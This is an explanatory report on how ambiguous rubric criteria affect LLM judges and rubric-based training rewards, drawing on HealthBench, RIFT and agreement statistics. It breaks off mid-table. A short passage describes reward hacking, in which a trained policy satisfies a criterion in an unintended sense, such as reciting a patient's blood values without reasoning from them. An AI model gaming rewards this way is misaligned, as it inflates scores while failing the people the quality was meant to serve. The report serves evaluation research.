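# Ambiguous criteria in rubrics for LLM judges and rubric-based rewards

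## Rubrics, judges and rewards, and what makes a criterion ambiguous

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays. AI developers now use them to grade the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the grader is usually another language model. Researchers call it the judge, though papers on training often call it a verifier or autorater. The judge receives a response and a criterion and returns a verdict, normally "met" or "not met". Developers then combine the verdicts into a score for comparing finished models or a reward for training a new one.

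Criteria such as "the response is helpful" and "the response gives complete information" can each mean several things. A judge has to apply one of those meanings to return a verdict, and it may not be the one the rubric's author intended or the one another judge would apply.

### From the classroom to the language model

Education researcher James Popham writes in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997) that the word "rubric" comes from the Latin *ruber*, red, after the large red letters monks used to open the sections of a copied book. Measurement specialists later borrowed it, he adds, for the rules they used to score compositions. The practice is a little older than this use of the word. Suskie (2015), in *An assessment beach read*, traces it to Paul Diederich of the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher. In 1961 Diederich and two colleagues analysed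 the comments of readers who had sorted thousands of student papers into piles using only their own taste. They found five factors behind the sorting: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. By 1974 Diederich had turned these into a rating slip with eight criteria on a five-point scale, with ideas and organization counting double. Two years of testing then produced descriptions of high, middle and low work for each criterion.

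Popham lists three parts of a rubric: the criteria, a definition of each quality level, and a scoring strategy. Under analytic scoring, the grader scores each criterion separately and may then add up the results. Under holistic scoring, the grader considers all the criteria together and gives one overall mark. Most rubrics for language models are analytic, and most of their criteria are binary. A binary criterion usually comes without a separate description of quality levels, so a single sentence has to specify both what to look for and how much of it is enough.

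Popham disliked criteria so general that they amount to saying good work is good, and criteria tied to one task. He conceded that task-specific criteria make scoring faster and agreement between scorers more likely, but thought students learn nothing about the wider skill from them. If forced to choose, he would have given up agreement. Builders of rubrics for language models mostly use task-specific criteria, writing new ones for every prompt.

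### How a judge applies a rubric

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source program that illustrates the usual procedure. The program calls each judge once per criterion, so that the judge's impression of one quality does not affect its verdict on another. Each call returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with an explanation of a sentence or two. The program then combines the verdicts using a rule the user chooses, called the rubric's aggregation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 binary criteria per case, also judges one criterion at a time, and it counts any malformed verdict as unmet.

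A cheaper alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating, which is holistic scoring again. Either way, the judge has only the rubric's wording, the conversation and the response, and can't ask the author what an unclear criterion means, as a human scorer could.

### HealthBench

The best-documented rubric collection is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models on health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 distinct criteria in total. A typical conversation has about eleven criteria.

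Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench to audit Google's AI-written search summaries, gives two examples. A response earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the response meets. The conversation's score is the sum of those criteria's points divided by the largest positive total available, as described in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan.

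Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, recur across 3,671 conversations. They cover critical behaviours such as sending an emergency patient to hospital. For these criteria, the benchmark includes a large set of human verdicts, which is rare. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 met-or-not-met judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response to one conversation under one criterion. The median case has two physicians, so a researcher can compare the judge with physicians and physicians with each other. The physicians disagree on more than a fifth of the cases. Arora and colleagues list "ambiguity in criteria" among the causes, along with unclear conversations and differences in specialty and risk tolerance.

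### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces responses, each response receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. Programs can't check medical advice or essays in this way, so developers long relied on reward models trained on human preferences, which give a score without a reason.

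In 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI instead used a fixed set of written principles to guide a model's feedback on other models' responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed the reward directly from a separate rubric for each prompt. For each of some 20,000 medical prompts, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The policy, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B), then produced 16 responses to each prompt. A judge (GPT-4o-mini) graded them, and the training algorithm favoured the higher-scoring ones within each set of 16.

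Their explicit version of the rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *k* the number of criteria and *w<sub>j</sub>* the weight of criterion *j*. The verdict *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. In training, Gunjal and colleagues gave Essential criteria a weight of 1.0, Important ones 0.7 and Optional ones 0.3.

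One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Three of its seven criteria are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Verdict if "about 150" covers 200 | Verdict if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids overcorrection | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
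| May mention that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85** | **0.7 / 2.0 = 0.35** |

Suppose the response recommends 200 mEq, explains the partial correction and leaves out the base deficit. A judge that accepts 200 as "about 150" gives it 0.85 and a stricter judge gives it 0.35, though neither has misread anything. In a group of 16 responses, a gap of that size can determine whether training makes this response more or less likely.

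Under the formula above, negative weights shrink the denominator and can push a score above 1. If a rubric has one criterion worth 5 and another worth −1, a response that meets only the first scores 5/4. HealthBench and *Autorubric* avoid this by dividing by the positive weights alone. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so meeting these criteria adds to the reward.

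In the best variant, the judge weighed the whole rubric into one rating instead of using the formula. The resulting policy beat one trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. The same model served as judge in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the gain may come from a closer fit to that judge, although the policy also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Training with a fixed list of four generic criteria, one of which required the response to be "genuinely helpful for their situation", produced a weaker policy. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic list leaving out what the particular prompt requires. The experiment changed wording and content together, so it doesn't show how much the vagueness of the generic criteria contributed.

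Rubric rewards have since spread well beyond medicine. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes developers adding them even to mathematics, where checking the final answer does not assess the quality of the reasoning. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several large production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, though the reports only partly document the practice.

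### What makes a criterion ambiguous

A criterion is ambiguous if its text allows two or more reasonable readings that give different verdicts on the same response. A reading that no sensible person would adopt does not count, and neither does a difference in reading that never changes a verdict. A criterion can therefore be harmless on one set of responses and ambiguous on another. For example, "about 150 mEq" causes no trouble while every response says 150 or 780. But training changes what the policy writes, and may shift it towards responses on which the readings give different verdicts.

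Some criteria contain a term with several senses. Another item in the bicarbonate rubric requires the response to "accurately incorporate" the patient's weight and blood values into the explanation. Incorporating a value could mean stating it or reasoning from it. A response that lists all the numbers in its opening line and never uses them again passes only in the first sense. The word "may" in the third row of the table is also ambiguous. The criterion's author presumably meant to give a bonus for mentioning the base deficit, but "may" also permits leaving it out, so a literal judge could decide that a response that never mentions it meets the criterion.

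Other criteria use a term that has a plain meaning but no clear threshold. Philosophers call such terms vague. Zheng and colleagues publish a bank of 73 general criteria that physicians consulted when they wrote rubrics for particular cases. One criterion is whether the system provides "sufficiently complete information" for a relatively safe and informed decision. The meaning of "complete" is clear here, but a reader can't tell from the wording whether two common risks are enough or whether it takes five.

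A criterion may also leave out an instruction that the grader needs. One criterion in the same bank is whether the system can take account of the user's circumstances, and it lists location, income, occupation, family duties, mobility and others. It does not specify whether a response must deal with all of these, the relevant ones, or any one of them. Every word is clear, but graders who fill the gap differently will return different verdicts. Shan and Shao call this underspecification, meaning that the criterion specifies what to evaluate but not how. They reserve "ambiguity" for broad terms such as "helpfulness", whose meaning depends on what the user wants. Here "ambiguous" covers both, because both lead to conflicting verdicts.

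The kinds often occur together. The criterion "Genuinely helpful for their situation" has no threshold, and "helpful" could mean either what the user asked for or what would do the user good. Telling the kinds apart is still useful because they need different fixes, which are choosing a sense, setting a threshold and supplying a missing instruction.

### Clear criteria that go wrong for other reasons

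A criterion can be clear and still measure the wrong thing. Hisada and colleagues found many such cases when they adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. For example, a criterion that credits a foreign emergency number is easy to apply, but the number is useless to a patient in Japan. In a case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug name with the Japanese one would have made the criterion penalise a true statement about the product's ingredients. The full adaptation changed the verdicts on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge simply graded again, although some of the modifications changed only the wording. The sign of a weight can also be wrong. The bicarbonate rubric includes a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks", with a weight of −1. Making that weight positive without also reversing the sentence would reward the policy for not mentioning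 the risks.

Other clear criteria are hard to apply. A response either cites a fictitious study or doesn't, but the judge may be unable to look the study up. One item in the bank that Zheng and colleagues published is whether the system is equally accurate across several languages, which a judge can't determine from a single response. *Autorubric* includes a "cannot assess" verdict for cases where the grader lacks the evidence.

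Raters also disagree over criteria that are clear but hard to apply, so disagreement alone does not prove ambiguity. A rough test is to give the raters what they lack, such as more time, a reference work or a specialist's advice. If their verdicts converge, the criterion was hard to apply. If they now agree on the facts about the response but still return different verdicts, the criterion's wording is ambiguous. When a criterion measures the wrong thing, the raters may agree from the start, while someone who knows the subject objects to the criterion itself.

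### Two harms

Ambiguous criteria harm evaluation when they lead raters to different verdicts, because a model's score then depends partly on who or what graded it. A change of judge can then look like a change in the model's quality. Narrower criteria seem to reduce this problem. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), case-specific items tied to observable behaviour gave more reproducible scores than several broad global ratings.

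In training, a policy can earn reward by satisfying a criterion in a sense its author never intended. Shan and Shao call this linguistic reward hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward while moving away from the quality the reward was meant to capture. It can happen even when judges agree perfectly. If every judge takes "incorporate" to mean "state", a policy that recites the patient's blood values and then ignores them earns the criterion's full weight each time.

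## Reading a criterion for rival meanings

A rubric's author can look for rival readings of a criterion before any judge applies it, using only the criterion and a few possible answers. The author can also find an unintended reading that all the judges share, which would not show up in agreement figures.

### Three criteria and eight readings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken several common types of blood pressure tablet, and in combination with some of them it can damage the kidneys. The user has not said which tablet they take. An invented rubric has three criteria: the response is helpful, the response is complete, and the response is safe. A model might give any of these answers:

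- The short answer: "Better not. Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and stop your tablets working as well, and the two together can harm your kidneys."
- The referral: "I can't say whether that is safe for you. Please ask your pharmacist or doctor before you take any."
- The detailed answer: "It depends on the tablet. Avoid ibuprofen with ramipril, losartan or a water tablet, because it can weaken them and harm your kidneys. With amlodipine, an occasional dose is less of a problem. Paracetamol is usually a better choice for pain."

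"Helpful" could mean that the response answers the question, in which case the short answer passes and the referral fails. It could also mean that the response addresses the need behind the question, which is probably pain relief. The short answer then fails because it rules out the user's painkiller without suggesting an alternative.

One grader might count a response as "complete" if it names the main risks, which the short answer does. A stricter grader might also require it to explain how the risks vary from tablet to tablet, which only the detailed answer does. An even stricter grader might require everything a pharmacist would ask about, such as dose, age and kidney disease, and all three answers would fail.

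"Safe" could mean that a user who follows the advice is unlikely to come to harm, in which case the referral passes easily. It could also mean that the response warns the user of the dangers, and the referral fails because it mentions none. Or it could mean that the response sends the user to a professional before they act, and then only the referral passes.

| Criterion | Reading | Short answer | Referral | Detailed answer |
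|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Answers the question | Met | Not met | Met |
| Helpful | Offers a way to treat the pain | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Complete | Names the main risks | Met | Not met | Met |
| Complete | Explains how risk varies by tablet | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Complete | Covers all a pharmacist would ask about | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Safe | Advice is unlikely to cause harm | Met | Met | Unclear |
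| Safe | Warns of the dangers | Met | Not met | Met |
| Safe | Sends the user to a professional first | Not met | Met | Not met |

Two judges can both apply the rubric as written and score the short answer differently. A judge looking for a direct answer, the main risks and harmless advice gives it three out of three, while one looking for pain relief, detail about each tablet and a referral gives it zero.

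The "unclear" entry comes from the remark about amlodipine. An occasional dose would harm few people who take that drug, but it could harm someone who also has a stomach ulcer. Choosing a sense of "safe" does not determine how small the risk has to be.

### Finding the readings

Rival readings do not always come to mind as easily as they do for "helpful". Lawyers find them by reading a rule narrowly, by its literal words, and then broadly, by its purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for language models. Under a rule to "minimize harm", a narrow reading covers only physical harm, and a broad one adds emotional or reputational harm. A broad reading of "safe" includes a danger that the table leaves out, which is that a user told "better not" might skip the blood pressure tablet and take the ibuprofen.

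The next step is to look for a plausible answer that passes under one reading and fails under the other. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, automated a similar search for policies such as university speech rules. They gave a language model two alternative policies at a time and asked it for cases that comply with one and violate the other. Raters then judged whether each policy permits each case. The disagreement on a case is

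$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the raters' average judgment, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted). The value is 0 if all the raters are sure and agree, and 1 if they split evenly. If three of five colleagues think that the referral meets "safe" and two do not, *d* is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. The average over all the cases is the policy's ambiguity score. It depends on the choice of cases, so a criterion tested only on easy answers will look clear.

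Dong et al. also asked every rater the opposite question, whether the policy prohibits the case. In one of their examples, a rule bans using AI for homework, and a student quizzes herself with AI. The rule does not prohibit this, but it does not clearly permit it either. Asking colleagues both "does this answer meet the criterion?" and "does this answer fail it?" can likewise reveal cases that a rubric does not settle.

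Asking a model to rate how ambiguous a text is seems to work less well. Dong and colleagues built a set of policies with a misleading tone, including some that sounded decisive but led raters to disagree about cases. Their score separated the clear policies from the divisive ones, but a language model's direct ratings did not. The validation is preliminary because most of the raters were simulated, and the comparison with human raters covered only 20 policies in one domain.

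Searching a rubric for vague words has a similar weakness. In their tests of *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch sorted 931 criteria by keyword and compared how often verdicts on them conflicted. The disagreement rate was 14% for criteria with words about depth, which sound vague, and 37% for criteria with a numerical threshold, although the second figure rests on only 30 judgments. The keyword categories are crude and overlap, so the comparison does not show that numbers cause disagreement, but it suggests that precise-looking criteria deserve the same inspection as vague ones.

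An author who inspects a criterion in advance will still miss some readings. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites earlier work on "criteria drift", in which people revised their criteria as they graded and found that some criteria made sense only in relation to the outputs they had seen. An author therefore needs to check for rival readings again once real responses arrive.

### What the wording leaves out

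Once an author has two readings of a criterion and an answer whose score depends on the reading, the next step is to identify what the criterion left out that would have ruled out one of them. Most of these gaps are of five kinds.

| Missing element | Example | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "The response is helpful" | Whether to credit a direct answer or a way to treat the pain |
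| Threshold | "The response is complete" | How many risks, in how much detail, are enough |
| Evidence to look for | "The drug information is accurate" | Which leaflet or guideline to check it against |
| Context or audience | "The response is safe" | Whether to picture a healthy adult taking one dose or an older patient with kidney disease |
| Rule for a compound item | "Covers risks such as raised blood pressure and kidney damage" | Whether one of the listed risks is enough |

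A criterion that uses the word "safe" needs to define it, set a threshold for it and specify the patient. The definition has to come first, because nobody can set a threshold for a quality they have not defined.

Graders may lack evidence within the response as well as outside it. For example, if a criterion requires a warning about kidney damage, they need to know whether "take care with ibuprofen" is enough or the response must mention the kidneys.

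Missing context can even make it unclear whether a criterion applies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), by Rao and Callison-Burch, includes a criterion on error recovery without stating when it applies, so a judge has to guess how to handle a dialogue that contains no errors. Criteria also often omit cultural context. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports particularly weak agreement among judges on cultural sensitivity, which models interpreted differently and which also shifted from language to language.

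Filling a gap means rewriting the rubric, which has its own risks. When the gap is between two criteria, such as what to do if the safest answer is not the most helpful, the rubric needs a rule for which criterion takes priority. Defining "safe" or "helpful" better would not resolve the conflict.

### RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric faults

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, offer a longer list of what can go wrong in a rubric, including faults that have nothing to do with ambiguity. Three experts at Snorkel AI, a data company, and its academic partners criticised 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some by models. They revised their categories over four rounds, until new rubrics stopped producing new faults. The first version of the paper lists eight "failure modes". A revised and retitled version lists nine, three of which concern the reliability of verdicts:

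- Subjective language is an evaluative term, such as "clear" or "appropriate", that the rubric does not tie to any objective expectation. The example is a single criterion worth 10 points: "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed."
- Ungrounded verification is a demand to check a fact without a reference, source or procedure for checking it. The example asks for totals on 30 invoices, and the criterion reads only "Totals are correct."
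- Non-atomicity is the bundling of several requirements into one item with no rule for partial credit, as in a summary that must be "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging".

The other six are missing criteria, rigid criteria, redundant criteria, criteria that a response can satisfy by padding, criteria that grade the wrong objective, and weights that do not match the importance of the requirements.

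The label "subjective language" covers missing definitions and thresholds, "ungrounded verification" covers missing evidence, and "non-atomicity" covers compound items. An unstated audience has no label of its own. The test for subjective language is also lenient, because any meaningful example or decision rule removes the label even if the term is still somewhat subjective. The wording "complete, for example by mentioning the kidneys" would probably not be labeled subjective, even though all three readings of "complete" in the ibuprofen case would still be possible.

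Qi and colleagues class ungrounded verification as a kind of ambiguity, but this report uses the term more narrowly. Here, "Totals are correct" counts as clear but hard to apply. The accuracy criterion in the ibuprofen rubric doesn't name a source, which makes it ambiguous if leaflets give different advice. If one tells patients to avoid the combination and another tells them to take care, graders who consult different leaflets will return different verdicts.

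The human annotation study appears in the first version. Annotators agreed with each other on 87% of labels. Their average Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic on which 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64. It was 0.73 for ungrounded verification, 0.59 for subjective language and 0.54 for non-atomicity, so even people with written decision rules often differed over whether a rubric had one of these faults. The faults were common:

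| Fault (first version of *RIFT*) | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Ungrounded verification | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Non-atomicity | 26.3% | 60.0% |

### Can a program find the faults?

The first version also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could label rubrics as the experts did. Qi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged rubrics that have the fault with the share of faulty rubrics that get flagged. The model scored 0.86 for subjective language and 0.44 for ungrounded verification. If about three-quarters of the test rubrics contained subjective language, as the prevalence figures suggest, a program that flagged every rubric would score about 0.85, almost as high as the model's score. For ungrounded verification, flagging every rubric would score about 0.62, more than the model did.

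In the revised version, Qi and colleagues report a more controlled experiment in which they deliberately damaged good rubrics. They produced 720 damaged variants from 60 expert rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. A model injected subjective language by replacing quantities and checkable conditions with words such as "reasonable" and "well-written". It injected ungrounded verification by deleting reference values and sources while keeping the demand for correctness, and non-atomicity by merging pairs of criteria into one.

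Qi and colleagues then computed quality signals for each rubric, such as the number of criteria and how essential a panel of five simulated experts considered each one. A classifier that used these signals identified the injected fault with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for a frontier model that read the rubric.

The classifier and the model had different tasks. The classifier, tested on 480 variants, was given the change in each signal from the undamaged original. The model, tested on 540 cases, was given only the rubric under review and could also answer that there was no fault. Someone writing a new rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with, so the model's result is closer to what an automatic review could achieve in practice. Even that result may be optimistic, because a real rubric tends to have several milder faults at once.

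Ambiguity was among the hardest flaws to detect. Deleting or merging criteria changes how many there are, and replacing a requirement with a superficial one sharply lowers the panel's ratings. Subjective language and ungrounded verification lowered relevance only slightly, and the classifier often confused them with each other. Its accuracy rose to 89.4% when Qi and colleagues merged this pair of categories and one other pair that it confused. The frontier model missed ungrounded verification in all 60 cases that contained it, probably because a criterion without its reference values still looks like an ordinary demand for accuracy.

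An author can find this gap by grading an answer with the criterion and writing down everything they had to look up or assume. The judge will also need everything on that list. Confusing the two faults can also lead to the wrong repair, because subjective language needs an anchor, such as an example of a passing answer, while ungrounded verification needs a source.

### Ambiguity collapse

A judge returns a verdict even if nobody has identified the rival readings of a criterion in advance. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this hides a decision. They define ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways in which people would normally debate and justify the choice. A judge that fails the referral on "safe" has chosen a reading in which safety requires a warning. The verdict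 "not met" doesn't show that choice, so a reader may mistake the verdict for a fact about the response.

One of their case studies is a rubric that OpenAI published for detecting political bias. It depends on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which people from different political traditions understand differently. They say definitions would help but would still leave borderline cases where the judge has to decide how much is enough. They also argue that agreement among judges could make the problem worse, because a reading shared by every model would look like the only possible one.

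Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic" and did not test any judges. Their evidence on how models apply rules comes mainly from He and colleagues, who gave five open models 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude and asked whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including one that requires a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that several moral positions are defensible.

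The figure does not establish that by itself, because one dissenting model out of five breaks unanimity. If each model made independent mistakes in 10% of cases, at least one would dissent in 41% of them. Reaching 85% would take an error rate of about a third, so random mistakes probably don't explain the results for the worst rules. But those rules may also have been hard for the models to apply, and we can't tell from the count whether the models disagreed for that reason or because they read the rules differently.

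He and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they told each model to read a rule narrowly, then broadly. They kept the conversations where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts and checked which verdict the model gave with no instruction. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though to different degrees, and on a few rules most of them leaned narrow. An uninstructed judge therefore has a default reading, and changing the judge may change that reading.

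*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compares such defaults with human readings on the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers using the same official regulation and model answer. The regulation does not specify how to grade an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits the decisive section of the legal code. On three answers of this kind, one examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two treated it as a flaw and gave 6 to 8.

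Of the 26 models, 22 averaged 5 points or more on those answers, three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and one averaged 2.3. None consistently graded as the strict examiner did. The three models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined most closely gave similar scores when they graded the answers again, so each applied a consistent interpretation, though not always the majority's. On one answer the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, while the three models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, apparently as a compromise. All three models mentioned the missing section in their explanations, so they differed from the examiners only over how many points to deduct for it.

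This supports the worry about agreement, though only on a very small sample from a single exam question. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) was 0.77 for the three models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Much of the models' apparent advantage in consistency came from none of them using the strict reading. A developer who picks the judge that best matches the average examiner will tend to exclude that reading without deciding to.

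There is thus fairly good evidence that judges choose one reading of an ambiguous criterion, though most of it does not come from the paper that named the problem. The evidence that they do so without disclosing it is weaker. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports that judges returned verdicts without stating the premise they had added, but in cases where criteria conflicted, not where the meaning of a single criterion was unclear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe wider harms, such as people losing the habit of arguing about contested terms, but for rubric grading these remain predictions.

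Second readings go unreported partly because the format allows a judge to answer only "met" or "not met". Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that works around this limit by having a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. When the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, because the conflict may mean that the text needs revision.

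## Measuring agreement on each criterion

In an agreement study, several people and several LLM judges grade the same responses, and the rubric's author compares their verdicts one criterion at a time. The comparison shows which criteria graders disagree on when they grade real responses, and it often reveals interpretations that the author didn't think of when reading the rubric closely.

### Setting up the study

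The choice of responses strongly affects measured agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas grouped HealthBench cases by how often physicians marked the answers as meeting the criteria. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the top group and 38.5% in the bottom group, where answers passed less than half the time. Part of this pattern is automatic, because an answer that half the physicians pass is one they disagree about. The pattern was weaker but still present when the measure of an answer's quality excluded the case being examined.

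It therefore helps to collect two batches. A random sample of the responses the rubric will grade shows how often verdicts conflict in normal use, and a batch of borderline responses shows where the criterion is ambiguous. One way to find borderline responses is to run a spare judge several times on each response and keep the ones on which its verdict changes. The study should then exclude that judge, because selecting responses this way would make it look less consistent than it is.

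The raters should include at least two people with the knowledge that the rubric assumes, and LLM judges from more than one developer. Each rater works alone and grades one criterion at a time. People and judges need the same instructions, or disagreement caused by the instructions will look like disagreement about the criterion. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, gives unusually precise instructions. A report satisfies a criterion only if it states or clearly paraphrases the required knowledge, including its essential qualifications. Mentioning a related topic is not enough, and annotators may not fill gaps from their own knowledge.

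Raters should also grade some responses twice. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators answered five questions a second time, which showed how often each of them repeated their own verdict. A rater who can't reproduce their own verdict on a criterion is unlikely to match anyone else's. HealthBench has only one verdict per physician per case, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. When an LLM judge grades a response twice, the second verdict may be a stored copy of the first, because *Autorubric* and similar programs can store verdicts to save money.

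The author should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their differences or a third person settles them, because the settled labels no longer show who disagreed. The calculation also needs enough responses per criterion. These are harder to collect when a rubric is written for a single prompt, because each criterion applies only to responses to that prompt. Models can easily produce dozens of responses, but people have to grade them. If grading that many is too expensive, the author can pool criteria with similar wording, though this may hide one bad criterion among several good ones.

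### The statistics, with an example

Suppose two pharmacists grade 100 responses to the ibuprofen question on two criteria, "the response is safe" and "the response is complete". Their verdicts fall into four cells:

| Criterion | Both "met" | Both "not met" | Only A "met" | Only B "met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Complete | 46 | 38 | 8 | 8 |

Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match. It is 84% for both criteria.

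Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, $p_e$, is how often the raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random while keeping the same overall pass rate. A negative kappa means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

On "safe", each pharmacist marks 88 responses as met and 12 as not met. Two random verdicts at those rates would both be "met" 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both "not met" 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12), so chance agreement is 78.9%. The pharmacists' agreement is 5.1 points above chance, out of a possible 21.1, which gives a kappa of about 0.24. On "complete", each pharmacist marks 54 responses as met and 46 as not met, so chance agreement is 50.3%. Their agreement is 33.7 points above chance, out of a possible 49.7, which gives a kappa of about 0.68.

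The gap reflects a real difference in how often the pharmacists agree that a response fails. When one marks a response as unsafe, the other does too in only 4 of 12 cases, compared with 38 of 46 when one marks a response as incomplete. Most of their agreement on "safe" comes from responses that both pass.

Even so, the lower kappa does not prove that "safe" is worded worse. Few responses failed "safe", so its kappa is imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.5 for "safe" and from about 0.5 to 0.8 for "complete". Adding responses that are likely to fail "safe" would narrow its interval. Kappa also varies with the pass rate, so it is risky to compare a criterion that most responses meet with one that about half meet. Publishing the four counts lets readers check this.

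Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated by pooling all the raters' verdicts and pairing them at random. It works with any number of raters, with graded scales, and when some raters haven't graded every item. Fleiss' kappa also handles more than two raters. On a scale with partial credit, weighted kappa counts a small difference between scores as less disagreement than a large one.

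Macro-F1 is often used to compare LLM judges with people. It treats one set of verdicts as correct and averages two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

| Statistic | Safe | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Macro-F1, with one pharmacist as the reference | 0.62 | 0.84 |
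| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The last row shows AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided pass rates than kappa, and it reverses the order of the two criteria. AC1 gives more weight to agreement on easy passes, while kappa depends more on whether raters find the same failures. Kappa is therefore more relevant for a safety criterion, which is meant to catch rare failures.

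Percentage agreement can be misleading for such a criterion. A judge that marked all 100 responses as safe would match either pharmacist on 88, which is more often than the pharmacists match each other. But its kappa would be 0 and its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

### How well people agree

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people generally consider a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. Agreement between people on the same items is a better standard for a judge than these fixed thresholds, because it shows how much agreement the criteria and responses allow.

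*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, made this comparison on 90 responses, each labelled by two people and the judge. *BLUEX v2* (2026) did the same with 200 verdicts on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of lawyers or finance professionals grade two models' responses to 101 tasks. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked two more experts in the same field to re-grade 1,127 pairs of a response and a criterion, taken from reports on physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

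| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
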